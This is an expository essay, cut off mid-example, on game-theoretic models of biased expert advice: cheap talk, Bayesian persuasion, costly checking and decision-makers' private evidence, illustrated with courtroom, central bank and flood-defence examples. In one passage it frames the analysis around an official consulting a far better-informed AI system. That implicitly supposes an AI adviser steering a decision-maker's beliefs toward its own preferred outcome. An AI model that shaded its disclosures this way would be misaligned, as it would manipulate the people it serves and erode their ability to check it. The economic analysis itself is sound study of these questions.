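# Decision-makers' independent information as a check on persuasion by experts

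## Biased advice and what a decision-maker can know independently

Strategic communication is the branch of game theory that studies advice from people who have a stake in what the listener does. The usual examples are lobbying, management consulting, and medical and financial advice. A decision-maker has to choose an action, and the right choice depends on a fact she does not know, such as how dangerous a drug is or how close the economy is to a recession. Economists call this fact the state. An adviser knows more about the state than she does, but he prefers a somewhat different action from the one that is best for her. The difference between the two actions is his bias.

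How far a biased adviser can influence a decision-maker ought to depend on her independent information, meaning anything she knows or can find out without going through him. She may already have some, or she may be able to pay for it or ask someone else. In some models, having more of it always protects her, and in others it does not. Much of the difference depends on how the adviser responds once he realises that he is not her only source. Nearly all of this work builds on two models that, in their basic form, give the decision-maker no independent information.

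### Advice that costs nothing to give

Cheap talk is advice that is free to send, that nobody can verify, and that binds nobody. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. In its textbook version, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The decision-maker picks a number, and her loss is the square of the distance between her number and the state. The adviser sees the state exactly, but he wants her number to equal the state plus b, where b is his bias. If b = 0.1 and the state is 0.4, he wants her to choose 0.5. She knows b but not the state.

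If the decision-maker simply believed the adviser, he would report 0.5 when the state is 0.4 and get exactly what he wants. His reports would not be honest, so she would be wrong to believe them. A lecture that MIT OpenCourseWare recorded in autumn 2025 gives the example of a presidential adviser who favours military intervention. He tells the president that this particular conflict is really serious, without saying that he is an interventionist. Subtracting 0.1 from every report would not solve the problem, because an adviser who expects the discount will add 0.2.

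Precise reports are therefore not credible, but vague ones can be. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning) the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects some incorrect statements in their proof, but the theorem still holds.

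The simplest informative case has two reports, "low" and "high", with a cut-off c between them. On hearing "low" the decision-maker knows only that the state is somewhere between 0 and c, so she chooses the midpoint, c/2. On hearing "high" she chooses (1 + c)/2. For the reports to be believable, an adviser who sees a state of exactly c must be indifferent between them; otherwise he would also want to misreport states just to one side. He wants c + b, so c + b has to lie halfway between her two possible actions:

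c + b = (2c + 1)/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.3 and her two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. The adviser does not always say "high" because exaggerating would push her action too far above the one he wants. In state 0.25 he would like her to choose 0.35. Saying "low" leads her to choose 0.15, which is 0.20 too low, while saying "high" leads her to choose 0.65, which is 0.30 too high. So he truthfully says "low".

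Without any advice the decision-maker chooses 0.5, and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With the two reports it is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, work through the same case and give the figure as 37/1200, about 0.031. So a good deal gets through, though a third report is impossible at this bias. The indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4, and three such intervals would not fit between 0 and 1. The same rule gives the most informative set of reports for other biases:

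| Bias b | Reports the adviser can credibly make | Cut-offs | Decision-maker's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

At b = 0.25 the cut-off reaches zero, "high" covers everything, and the adviser conveys nothing.

Whatever the bias, there is also an equilibrium, called babbling, in which the decision-maker ignores the adviser and he, knowing this, says nothing useful. This complicates comparisons between models. Most work assumes that the two sides reach the most informative equilibrium, which both would prefer in this version of the model. The adviser's expected loss is always the decision-maker's plus b². At b = 0.1, his loss is about 0.041 in the most informative equilibrium, 0.093 under babbling, and only 0.01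 if she could trust him to tell her the exact state. His inability to make a believable promise of honesty therefore raises his expected loss by as much as hers.

### Advice under a rule fixed in advance

In the other basic model, Bayesian persuasion, the adviser has that ability to promise. Before the facts are known, he publicly commits to a rule for what will be revealed in each state, and he cannot depart from it later. The rule need not be honest or complete.

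The standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), has a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. Before seeing any evidence, both believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, which is their prior. The judge's probability of guilt after seeing the evidence is her posterior. She values a just verdict at 1 and an unjust one at 0, so she convicts when her posterior is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor wants.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness, but he is legally required to report the full outcome.

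Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would give the prosecutor 30 convictions. The best investigation for him is less accurate and returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and "innocent" for the other 40. When the judge sees "guilty", her posterior probability of guilt is 0.5, and she convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, even though the judge knows that 70 of the defendants are innocent and knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

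The prosecutor cannot raise the conviction rate above 60%. Bayes' rule requires the judge's posteriors to average to her prior of 0.3, and they do, because her posterior is 0 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in the other 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this averaging requirement is the only restriction that rationality places on him. He therefore gets the most convictions by raising her belief only to 0.5, the lowest at which she will convict.

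The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she had acquitted everybody without hearing any evidence, she would have been right in 70 cases. With the investigation she correctly acquits 40 and correctly convicts 30, which is again 70. Although the evidence is genuine and she uses it correctly, only the prosecutor benefits. Each time she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so even a little more information at that moment would help her, and the case for giving her the power to check starts from this fact.

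In this example, the prosecutor's ability to commit raises convictions from none to 60 in 100. If he could privately see the result and then announce whatever he liked, he would always announce "guilty", so the judge would learn nothing and go back to acquitting everyone. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives an adviser who always wants the same one of two actions as a case where cheap talk conveys no information.

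Whether real advisers can commit in advance to how they will gather and disclose information is open to argument. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and to clinical trials, whose designers must register them before enrolling anybody if they want a major journal to consider the results. Wolitzky thinks the assumption of commitment is often inappropriate. It is still useful, because Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the adviser a larger gain. Where commitment is doubtful, the gain they calculate is therefore the most he could get from persuasion.

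### Why more information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

Without an adviser, the judge has only her prior of 0.3 and a free test. How much the test helps depends on its precision, meaning how reliably it points to the truth. If it is right 80% of the time for guilty and innocent defendants alike, a positive result raises her posterior to about 0.63 and she convicts. She then gets 80 verdicts in 100 right, up from 70 without the test. If it is right only 60% of the time, a positive result raises her posterior to about 0.39, so she acquits whatever the result and still gets 70 right.

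The reasoning is general because she can always ignore the information and do what she would have done without it. Her best plan with the information is therefore at least as good, on average, as her best plan without it. Some individual decisions can still be worse. The 80% test leads her to convict 14 innocent people she would otherwise have acquitted, as well as 24 guilty people who would have gone free. The argument also assumes that she interprets the test correctly and that it costs her nothing.

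It also assumes that everything else she learns stays the same. That assumption fails when she has an adviser, because he chooses what to tell her partly by working out what she will do with it. In the cheap-talk example with b = 0.1, the adviser who saw 0.25 truthfully said "low" because "high" would have overshot. Now suppose the decision-maker has some private evidence about the state. If he says "high", her evidence will tend to pull her estimate back towards the truth, perhaps to 0.45. If he says "low", it might raise her estimate to 0.20. He wants 0.35, so "high" now misses by 0.10 and "low" by 0.15, and he says "high". The cut-off at 0.3 no longer holds, because her evidence keeps his exaggeration from moving her too far.

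Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, proves that however weak a decision-maker's private signal is, some advisers who would have told her something without it will tell her nothing once she has it. In some cases, the advice she loses is worth more than the evidence she gains. Promising to ignore her own evidence does not solve the problem, because the adviser does not believe her. He knows that once he has spoken, looking at the evidence can only help her, just as it would if she were deciding without an adviser.

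Under Bayesian persuasion, the adviser instead reacts by redesigning his rule. Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, find that when there are two states and two actions, as in the courtroom, being able to buy her own information leaves a decision-maker at least as well off. With more states and actions, it can leave her worse off, because the adviser may respond by revealing less.

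### What kind of independent information, and to what effect

Several different things go under the name of independent information, and they act on the adviser in different ways.

An adviser has to take into account the information a decision-maker already holds when he speaks. He may know roughly how good that information is, but he usually does not know its content, so he can only partly predict how she will react to a given message. She cannot sensibly ignore her own information after hearing him, which is why having it can do harm.

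A decision-maker who can buy information after hearing an adviser will do so only if his advice leaves her enough reason to look further. Matysková and Montes show that in their model she never buys any, because the adviser always discloses enough to make further inquiry not worth its price. The price therefore affects what he discloses even though she never pays it.

A second adviser, like the first, has his own interests and can withhold information. Moreno de Barreda notes that in the standard models of several advisers, there is always an equilibrium in which the decision-maker listens to one and ignores the others, who then have no reason to say anything informative. By that reasoning, consulting a second adviser need not leave her worse off than consulting one, whereas having private evidence can make her worse off.

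The question, then, is whether independent information limits what a biased adviser can get the decision-maker to do, and whether it improves her decisions. These are separate matters. An adviser whom her private evidence has reduced to babbling has no influence left, and she may be deciding worse than before. Both matter to an official who consults an AI system that knows far more than she does and who is wondering whether to keep her other sources. Economists and political scientists have given roughly six answers:

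- The power to check restrains the adviser, who has to reveal more in order to keep her from looking for herself.
- Knowledge she already has can silence honest advice, because it takes away the penalty for exaggerating.
- A persuader who can estimate what she is likely to know will design his disclosures around it and keep most of his influence.
- Attention is the real constraint, since learning takes effort even when the information is free, and she will choose to absorb only part of what is available (economists call this rational inattention).
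- Cheap advice drives out independent checking: once an adviser is good enough, her own inquiries stop paying for themselves and she gives them up, which economists call crowding out.
- A second adviser, particularly one with different interests, can do much of the work that her own information would do.

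## The view that the power to check restrains the adviser

In the courtroom example, the judge convicts on evidence that leaves her thinking guilt and innocence are equally likely. If she could make even a modest inquiry of her own, she would want to make it then, and some defendants the prosecutor expected to convict would go free. A prosecutor who knows this has a reason to bring better evidence from the start.

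Matysková and Montes turned this reasoning into a model, first in a 2021 working paper and then in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2023. They start from Bayesian persuasion, with disclosure free for the adviser, and add a stage in which the decision-maker sees what his disclosure rule produces and may gather further information about the state before acting. She can choose any test, from a faint hint to complete proof, but the more she learns, the more is deducted from her payoff. In their simplest example, a shop lets a customer listen to a song from a record, and she can then search online before deciding whether to buy it.

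### What the judge would pay to find out

The example below adds Matysková and Montes's price of information to Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom, and its numbers appear in neither paper. The prior probability of guilt is still 0.3 and a right verdict is still worth 1. The only change is that the judge can now order an inquiry after seeing the prosecutor's evidence.

The cost of an inquiry depends on how much uncertainty it removes. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a probability of guilt p equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is zero when the judge is certain and reaches its maximum, 0.69, when p is 0.5. An inquiry costs k times the amount by which the judge expects it to reduce entropy.

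Suppose k = 1 and the judge thinks guilt is a coin toss. An inquiry that settled the matter would cost 0.69 but raise her chance of a right verdict by only 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, so she would not carry it out. A weaker inquiry, one that moves her probability of guilt to either 0.73 or 0.27, costs 0.11 and raises her chance of a right verdict by 0.23, to 0.73. The gain is about twice the cost, and no other inquiry has a larger gain after subtracting its cost.

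If she is more confident to begin with, she has less to gain. At k = 1, once her probability of guilt is above 0.73 or below 0.27, no inquiry is worth its price, so she convicts or acquits at once. Matysková and Montes call these ranges the non-learning regions, one for each action. Between them lies the learning region, where she is unsure enough to look further before deciding. The upper boundary is

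e^(1/k) / (1 + e^(1/k)),

and the lower one is 1 minus that. Cheaper information widens the learning region from both sides. When she cannot check at all, the learning region disappears, and the two non-learning regions meet at 0.5.

### Why the adviser does the checking himself

If the prosecutor keeps his old investigation, it returns "guilty" for 60 defendants, each guilty with probability 0.5. Since 0.5 is inside the learning region, the judge orders an inquiry in all 60 cases. In half of them the probability of guilt rises to 0.73 and she convicts; in the other half it falls to 0.27 and she acquits. The prosecutor gets 30 convictions instead of 60, and the judge pays for 60 inquiries.

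After checking once, the decision-maker is always in a non-learning region, where she does not want to check again. In this model the cost of a check depends only on the beliefs she starts from and the beliefs she may end with, so two checks in a row cost the same as a single check that gives her the same information. If a second check were worthwhile at a belief of 0.73, she would have chosen the larger check at the start.

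That lets the prosecutor do her checking himself. Investigation costs him nothing and he can design it freely, so he can include the test she would have ordered. He now reports strong evidence in 30 cases (a 0.73 probability of guilt), weak evidence in another 30 (0.27), and innocence in the remaining 40. None of these reports gives her a reason to check further. She reaches the same verdicts as when she did the checking, so he is no worse off, and she saves her fees. He can do the same with any investigation that would have led her to check, so there is always an equilibrium in which she buys no information.

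The prosecutor can usually do better still. The judge acquits all 30 defendants whose probability of guilt is 0.27, though about 8 of them are guilty. By investigating these 30 further, he can clear 19 completely and leave a group of 11, made up of the 8 guilty defendants and 3 innocent ones, in which the probability of guilt is again 0.73. At 0.73 the judge is indifferent between convicting and checking, and ties again go the prosecutor's way, so she convicts all 11. That brings him to 41 convictions, the most he can get when k = 1.

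The table gives the result at other prices. Its last column shows what the judge could achieve through her own inquiries, minus what she would pay for them, if there were no prosecutor.

| Price of information, k | Probability of guilt at which she convicts | Convictions per 100 | Right verdicts per 100 | Right verdicts per 100 without a prosecutor, less fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking possible | 0.50 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
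| 2 | 0.62 | 48 | 82 | 70 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 41 | 89 | 70.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 34 | 96 | 76 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 31 | 99 | 85 |

At k = 2, information costs so much that a judge working alone, starting from a 0.3 probability of guilt, would never gather any. The option to gather it still raises her right verdicts from 70 to 82 per hundred, because the prosecutor has to bring her close to undecided, and at that point an inquiry would be worth its cost. At k = 1, her own inquiries add about a quarter of a right verdict per hundred when she works alone, while the prosecutor's wish to forestall them adds 19.

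The threat of checking works even if the judge never promises to check. If the adviser leaves her belief at 0.6 when k = 1, she will check because doing so is then in her own interest. Her decision depends on the size of k relative to the stakes. A judge who gets 2 for each right verdict and faces k = 1 behaves exactly like one who gets 1 and faces k = 0.5, so the same ability to investigate restrains an adviser more on important questions than on minor ones.

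Matysková and Montes prove that an adviser's expected payoff never rises when it becomes easier for the decision-maker to gather her own information, whatever the number of states and actions. Easier access shrinks the set of beliefs at which she will act without looking further, and the adviser has to choose among ways of informing her that leave her beliefs inside that set.

Some of this carries over to other ways of learning. *Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration* (2024) models a decision-maker who can learn about the state over time from the results of his own actions, which may harm the adviser. In equilibrium he never explores and relies entirely on the adviser's information.

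### When cheaper checking leaves the decision-maker worse off

Matysková and Montes find that making information easier to get never hurts the decision-maker when there are two states and two actions. This finding assumes that the adviser has something to gain from persuasion. An adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about the right action in each state tells her everything, however hard it is for her to check. One who always wants the same action, like the prosecutor, tells her just enough that she takes it without checking, which means telling her more as checking gets easier.

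This can fail once there are three actions. Their main counterexample has five, and an interest-rate decision can illustrate it. Suppose the economy is equally likely to need higher or lower rates. A central banker can move rates by half a point or a quarter of a point in either direction, or leave them alone. If she knew the right direction, she would move half a point, but her staff economist would want her to move only a quarter. (In the paper's terms, the state is −1 or 1, and the actions are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. She wants an action equal to twice the state, he wants one equal to the state, and each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the one they want.) With no information, both would want rates left alone.

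When she cannot check, the economist's best rule is to tell her which direction is more likely, leaving a 1 in 8 chance that it is the wrong one. That much doubt makes her just willing to settle for a quarter-point move. With any less doubt, she would move half a point, which he wants to avoid.

If she can check, this rule stops working. A decision-maker has most to gain from an inquiry when she is torn between two actions, and at 1 in 8 she is torn between a quarter and a half. She would look further, and often she would become sure enough to make the larger move. To prevent that, the economist has to leave her firmly settled on a quarter of a point, which means leaving her less sure of the direction. The figures below follow from their formula for his best rule. (Payoffs here are squared distances, so the prices are not comparable with those in the courtroom.)

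| Price of information, k | Chance that the suggested direction is wrong | Central banker's expected loss | Economist's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking possible | 12.5% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 15.6% | 2.25 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 20.8% | 2.67 | 0.83 |
| Below 5.997 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

As the price of a check falls from prohibitive to 6, both of them lose. The central banker never pays for a check, and she would do better if she could commit to having no other source. Just below 6, she would not make a quarter-point move without checking, whatever she believed, so the economist cannot get the outcome he wants. He then reveals the state completely, because that at least spares both of them a move in the wrong direction.

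Here, as in the courtroom, the adviser moves the decision-maker away from the belief at which she is torn between two actions. He wants the judge, who is torn between acquitting and convicting, to be surer, and the central banker, who is torn between a moderate move and a drastic one, to be more doubtful. Whether easier checking helps therefore depends on what the adviser fears the decision-maker will do if she becomes surer. If he fears she will go too far, the power to check can leave her with less information.

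Matysková and Montes also reverse the roles, so that the central banker is the cautious one. She would never move more than a quarter of a point, and the economist would like half a point. He cannot get the larger move, so the best he can do is make sure she does not get the direction wrong. He therefore reveals everything, however easy or hard it is for her to check, and her ability to check makes no difference.

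### A check with a fixed price and fixed precision

A decision-maker can seldom buy exactly as much information as she wants. A laboratory, for example, offers a particular test with a known error rate at a known fee. Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger (2020), in *Testing, Disclosure and Approval*, study a certifier who approves or rejects applicants based on what they choose to disclose and what she finds out herself. After a disclosure, she can pay a fixed fee for a result of fixed precision. They find that if she cannot commit in advance to how much she will test, applicants may disclose less. They also find that she may prefer to commit to the more expensive or less accurate of two tests.

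This can happen with only two states and two actions, as a version of the courtroom example shows. Matysková and Montes work through a similar case, with a shop and a customer, to show where their own result fails. Suppose the only check the judge can buy is a test that costs 0.02 and is right 80% of the time for guilty and innocent defendants alike. She will use it whenever the probability she assigns to guilt is between 0.22 and 0.78. To avoid the test altogether, the prosecutor would have to raise that probability to 0.78, which would give him 38 convictions.

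The prosecutor can do better by deliberately sending the judge weak cases. His best investigation leaves 14 defendants with a 0.78 probability of guilt, whom she convicts outright, and the other 86 with a 0.22 probability, at which she is just willing to pay for the test. She convicts the 28 or so who test positive, which gives him about 43 convictions in all. About 13 of those who test positive are innocent, so the test's errors now add to his convictions. After fees, the judge's payoff equals 78 right verdicts per 100, which is no more than she would get by testing everyone with no prosecutor.

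If the fee rises to 0.10, she will test only when the probability of guilt is between 0.30 and 0.70, and the prosecutor will no longer gain from weak cases. His evidence instead raises the probability to 0.70. She convicts 43 defendants on that evidence and is right in 87 cases out of 100 without paying for any tests, so she is clearly better off with the fee five times as high.

The prosecutor's manoeuvre depends on the judge's check being a fixed test. If she could acquire any amount of information, she would choose how precise an inquiry to order in a weak case, and he could run the same inquiry himself at no loss. With a fixed test, he cannot copy her behaviour as easily. His evidence and her test together are more informative than the test alone, and if he supplied a result like the test's, she might still want to run the test as well.

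In an earlier version, Bizzotto, Rudiger and Vigier (2019) add that access to cheaper or more accurate information can lower the overall quality of certification, and that committing to simple testing rules can help. In the courtroom, the judge might commit to testing only defendants she would convict on the prosecutor's evidence alone. With the fee back at 0.02, a defendant at 0.22 would then go free without a test. The prosecutor would have to bring the probability of guilt up to 0.78, and the judge would be right in about 92 cases. She would find the rule hard to keep, though, because she would want to test a defendant at 0.4, and a prosecutor who expected her to give in would go back to sending weak cases.

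The decision-maker's choice of test can also help restrain the adviser. In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, Lichtig and Mass (2024) let the decision-maker choose a test, and the adviser sees which one she has chosen before he decides whether to disclose his information. The most informative test would always give the same result in the same state, but the best test for her is partly random, because she gives up some precision to encourage him to disclose.

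Matysková and Montes's argument can also fail when checking is flexible, because it assumes that information is equally hard to get however much the decision-maker already knows. Someone who is already fairly well informed may find it easier to learn more, because she knows where to look and whom to ask. If the adviser runs her inquiry for her, she may therefore go on to check things she would otherwise have left alone. They build an example of this kind in which the adviser's only optimal rule leaves her to do some checking herself.

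### When disclosure costs the adviser something

The prosecutor can take over the judge's inquiry only because investigating costs him nothing. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, drop that assumption. Their adviser faces an audience, such as consumers deciding whether to accept a product. More informative disclosure costs him more. Each member of the audience has a private cost of checking, and a check always reveals the state completely. Checks occur in equilibrium, and would even if disclosure were free, because a check cannot be partial.

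In this setting, cheaper checking can leave everybody worse informed, even with two states and two actions. In one example that meets their conditions, a product is good with probability 0.2, and the audience accepts it once that probability reaches 0.5. At first, the cost of a check is spread evenly across people between 0 and 1, where 1 is the loss from a wrong decision. The seller's disclosure reveals that the product is bad 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it raises the audience's probability that the product is good to 0.5, and half of them check. On average, 20% of people check and 10% make the wrong decision.

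Suppose the cost of a check falls by half, so that it varies between 0 and 0.5. If the seller kept disclosing as before, everybody at a belief of 0.5 would check, and his favourable news would win over only people who were going to find out the truth anyway. Disclosure would no longer cover its cost, so he discloses nothing and the audience's belief stays at 0.2. The share of people who check doubles to 40%, and the share who decide wrongly rises to 12%. Counting the cost of the checks, the average person is slightly worse off, and the seller is worse off too.

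The seller can also gain from cheaper checks. If someone who has heard discouraging news then finds that the product is good, she accepts it, and the seller has won her over without paying for the evidence. Matysková and Montes's result that an adviser never gains from cheaper checking therefore depends on disclosure being free. However, cheaper checking does not always do damage in models where people check in equilibrium. Lukyanov and Safaryan point to a 2026 model by Yang, with a continuous range of states and free disclosure, in which cheaper checking makes the final decision at least as likely to be right when all states are equally likely.

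### What an unused power to check is worth

These models differ on whether a decision-maker gains when checking gets easier, but in all of them the number of checks she makes is a poor guide to how much being able to check helps her. In the last example, the number of checks doubles while decisions get worse. In the courtroom with flexible inquiries, the judge makes no checks, yet she does far better than she would if she could not check.

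A judge's budget for inquiries can prevent wrongful convictions even if she never spends it. Suppose a court reviews the budget after 100 trials at k = 1 and finds it unspent, because the prosecutor's evidence was always good enough. If the court cuts the budget, the prosecutor goes back to 60 convictions in the next 100 trials. The number of innocent people convicted rises from 11 to 30, and right verdicts fall from 89 to 70. The court could not have learned this from its files, because the budget affected how the prosecutor designed his investigations, before any case reached the judge.

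The evidence in the new files is as genuine as before, so they look normal too. The judge could tell that the prosecutor's investigations had become less thorough, because she knows how he designs them. To notice the change, an official who sees only the results would have to find out afterwards which defendants were guilty, and that takes the same kind of independent inquiry the court has just stopped paying for.

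A gradual loss has the same effect. Suppose nobody cuts the budget, but experienced investigators leave and each inquiry becomes harder to carry out, so that k rises from 0.5 to 1 and then to 2. The judge's correct verdicts fall from 96 to 89 to 82 in 100, yet at every stage her record shows that she has never needed to check. This happens only if the prosecutor notices that her inquiries have become harder. If he still believed that k was 0.5, he would keep bringing the same evidence as before.

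## The view that a decision-maker's own knowledge can silence honest advice

The prosecutor in the courtroom chose his method of investigation in advance, and the judge would investigate for herself only if his evidence left her in doubt. Most advisers, however, can only talk, and many decision-makers know something before the conversation starts. The adviser cannot stop the decision-maker from using what she knows, and her knowledge changes the consequences he faces if he lies. Moreno de Barreda gives the fullest account of how this can end honest advice, starting with an example simple enough to work out by hand.

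### A survey that makes the engineer dishonest

Her numbers fit the case of a mayor deciding how much of a budget to spend on flood defences. The right amount is nothing, half or all of it, each equally likely. Her engineer knows which, but he always wants her to spend that amount plus a third of the budget. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between what the mayor spends and what that person wants her to spend.

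If the mayor has no evidence, the engineer can credibly tell her whether she needs any defences, but not how much to spend on them. When he says she needs some, she spends three-quarters of the budget, halfway between the two remaining possibilities. When she needs none, he would still like her to spend a third of the budget. If he tells the truth, she spends nothing and his loss is (1/3)², or 0.111. If he claims she needs defences, she spends 5/12 of the budget more than he wants and his loss is (5/12)², or 0.174. He therefore tells the truth, and her expected loss is 1/24, or 0.042.

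Now give the mayor a survey whose result the engineer does not see. The columns show how often it gives each reading in each state:

| Survey reading | Nothing needed | Half needed | All needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 15% | 0% |
| Half | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| All | 0% | 15% | 70% |

Suppose again that the mayor needs nothing and the engineer claims she needs defences. Seven times in ten the survey reads "nothing". Because she believes the engineer that she needs half or all, she takes the low reading as a sign that she needs half, and spends half. The other three times the survey reads "half" and she spends 0.65. The engineer's expected loss from lying is now 0.0495, less than half the 0.111 he loses by being honest. He will therefore make the claim whatever the truth is, so she can learn nothing from it. She has to decide on the survey alone, and her expected loss rises to 6/85,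 or 0.071.

| What the mayor has to go on | Her expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.167 |
| The survey | 0.071 |
| The engineer's honest report | 0.042 |
| Both, if the engineer stayed honest | 0.028 |

The survey on its own removes more than half of her loss, but it leaves her worse off because she no longer gets the engineer's advice, which would have removed more. The engineer's expected loss rises too.

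### The information effect and the risk effect

If an adviser's loss is the squared distance between the action he wants and the action the decision-maker takes, his expected loss is the squared distance between the action he wants and her average action, plus the variance of her action. The variance measures how unpredictable she is to him. Her private evidence lowers the first part of his expected loss but raises the variance.

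Moreno de Barreda calls the first change the information effect. The survey lowers the mayor's average response to the lie from 0.75 to 0.545, much nearer to the third of the budget the engineer wants, which cuts this part of his loss from 0.174 to 0.045. The second change, the risk effect, adds 0.005 to his loss because he no longer knows whether she will spend 0.5 or 0.65. The risk effect favours honesty by making vague claims less attractive to him, but here it is far too small to matter.

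She shows that the information effect is also the larger one when the state can be anything between 0 and 1 and the signal's errors fall evenly on either side of the truth. A rough calculation for a very noisy signal shows why. Suppose the adviser's higher report covers an interval of length L, and the decision-maker moves a small fraction w of the way from its midpoint towards her signal. If the adviser's state is at the bottom of the interval, this lowers her average action by wL/2. That action was L/2 − b too high for him, so his squared miss falls by about wL(L/2 − b). The variance of her action adds about wL²/12 to it. In equilibrium L is at least 4b, so the reduction is at least wL²/4, three times the amount the variance adds.

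Both effects are stronger for a wide, vague report than for a narrow one, because she relies more on her own evidence when the adviser has told her less. On balance, the vague report becomes relatively more attractive to the adviser. An adviser who was indifferent between "low" and "high" now prefers "high", so the cut-off has to move down until the adviser there is indifferent, leaving "low" with a smaller range and "high" with a larger one.

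At a bias of 0.25, the point at which advice fails even without private evidence, an adviser in state 0 is indifferent between admitting it and saying nothing. Any private evidence the decision-maker has makes saying nothing better for him without changing what he gets from admitting the state, so even the weakest signal silences some advisers with biases just below 0.25. Moreno de Barreda also proves that for any bias, however small, a precise enough signal ends communication. If the decision-maker relies on such a signal alone when the state is 0, her estimate will be slightly too high, because no state lies below 0. An adviser who wants a slightly higher action prefers that to telling her the exact state.

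Losing the advice does no harm when her own signal is that precise, but middling and weak signals can leave her worse off. Suppose the adviser's bias is 0.05 and her signal has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, about as large as the spread of the state itself. The adviser still chooses among three reports, but the cut-offs between them fall from 0.13 and 0.47 to 0.09 and 0.39. The poorer advice raises her expected loss by 0.0054 and the signal lowers it by 0.0051, so the loss rises from 0.0159 to 0.0162.

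That is a loss of only 2%, but at this bias a signal with normally distributed errors makes her worse off whenever its standard deviation is above about 0.17. She does worst at 0.193, where the adviser drops from three reports to two. When the standard deviation is below 0.09, he says nothing useful. If the errors are instead spread evenly up to some maximum, the signal harms her only when that maximum is between 0.302 and 0.343. She is worse off partly because the interval that grows is the top one, where she knows least and most needs his help.

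Having to pay for the signal can make the advice even less informative. Suppose the signal costs enough that the decision-maker buys it after "high" but not after "low". Unlike the prosecutor, who had to bring better evidence to forestall the judge's inquiry, an adviser near the cut-off wants her to check. The signal would limit the effect of his exaggeration, but he can get her to buy it only by exaggerating. For biases between 1/12 and 1/4, Moreno de Barreda finds a range of prices at which he tells her less than he would if the signal were free.

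*In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that a decision-maker who does research before consulting an expert can end up with beliefs under which even the best available advice is poor.

### Worse advice and better decisions

A decision-maker can lose some advice without making worse decisions. In *Expert advice for amateurs*, Lai (2014) studies a decision-maker who knows only whether the state lies above or below a dividing line, and an adviser who does not know where that line is. She responds less to what he says, and his advice becomes more biased. In Lai's examples, having this knowledge still benefits her on average when the adviser's bias is moderate.

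A simpler version, with the line fixed at 0.5, shows why. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser can credibly tell a decision-maker with no information of her own whether the state is below or above 0.3. Suppose the state is 0.25, so that he wants her to choose 0.35. If he says "low", she chooses 0.15. If he says "high" and she knows that the state is below 0.5, she concludes that it is between 0.3 and 0.5 and chooses 0.4. That is closer to what he wants, so he prefers to exaggerate. He can now credibly tell her only whether the state is in the bottom tenth of the half she already knows it to be in. Her expected loss is still only 0.015, compared with 0.031 when she has better advice but no knowledge of her own. It would be 0.013 if he still reported honestly whether the state was below or above 0.3.

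Lai also finds that being informed leaves some decision-makers worse off. This probably happens to someone whose line falls near 0 or 1, because she learns almost nothing from it and the adviser, who cannot see the line, treats her like everyone else.

An informed decision-maker can sometimes catch an adviser in a lie, for instance when she knows that the state is below 0.5 and he says it is above 0.6. This may not keep him honest, because knowing that his statement is false does not tell her the true state, and she still has to choose something. Lai, in the online appendix to *Expert Advice for Amateurs*, shows that if she settles on a fairly high estimate after catching him, the adviser may get closer to what he wants than he would have by telling the truth.

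Moreno de Barreda notes that if the error in the decision-maker's signal has a known maximum, she could get the whole truth from the adviser by threatening to take an absurdly low action whenever the adviser's report conflicts with her evidence. The threat is not credible, because to carry it out she would have to act as if the state were one that her own signal has ruled out.

### When she knows as much as he does

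Ishida and Shimizu (2009), in *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a committee chair must approve or reject a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. She and her adviser each have one piece of evidence, and his is right 80% of the time. Each gets a payoff of 1 if the decision is right. She also gets 0.1 if she approves, and he gets 0.1 if she rejects.

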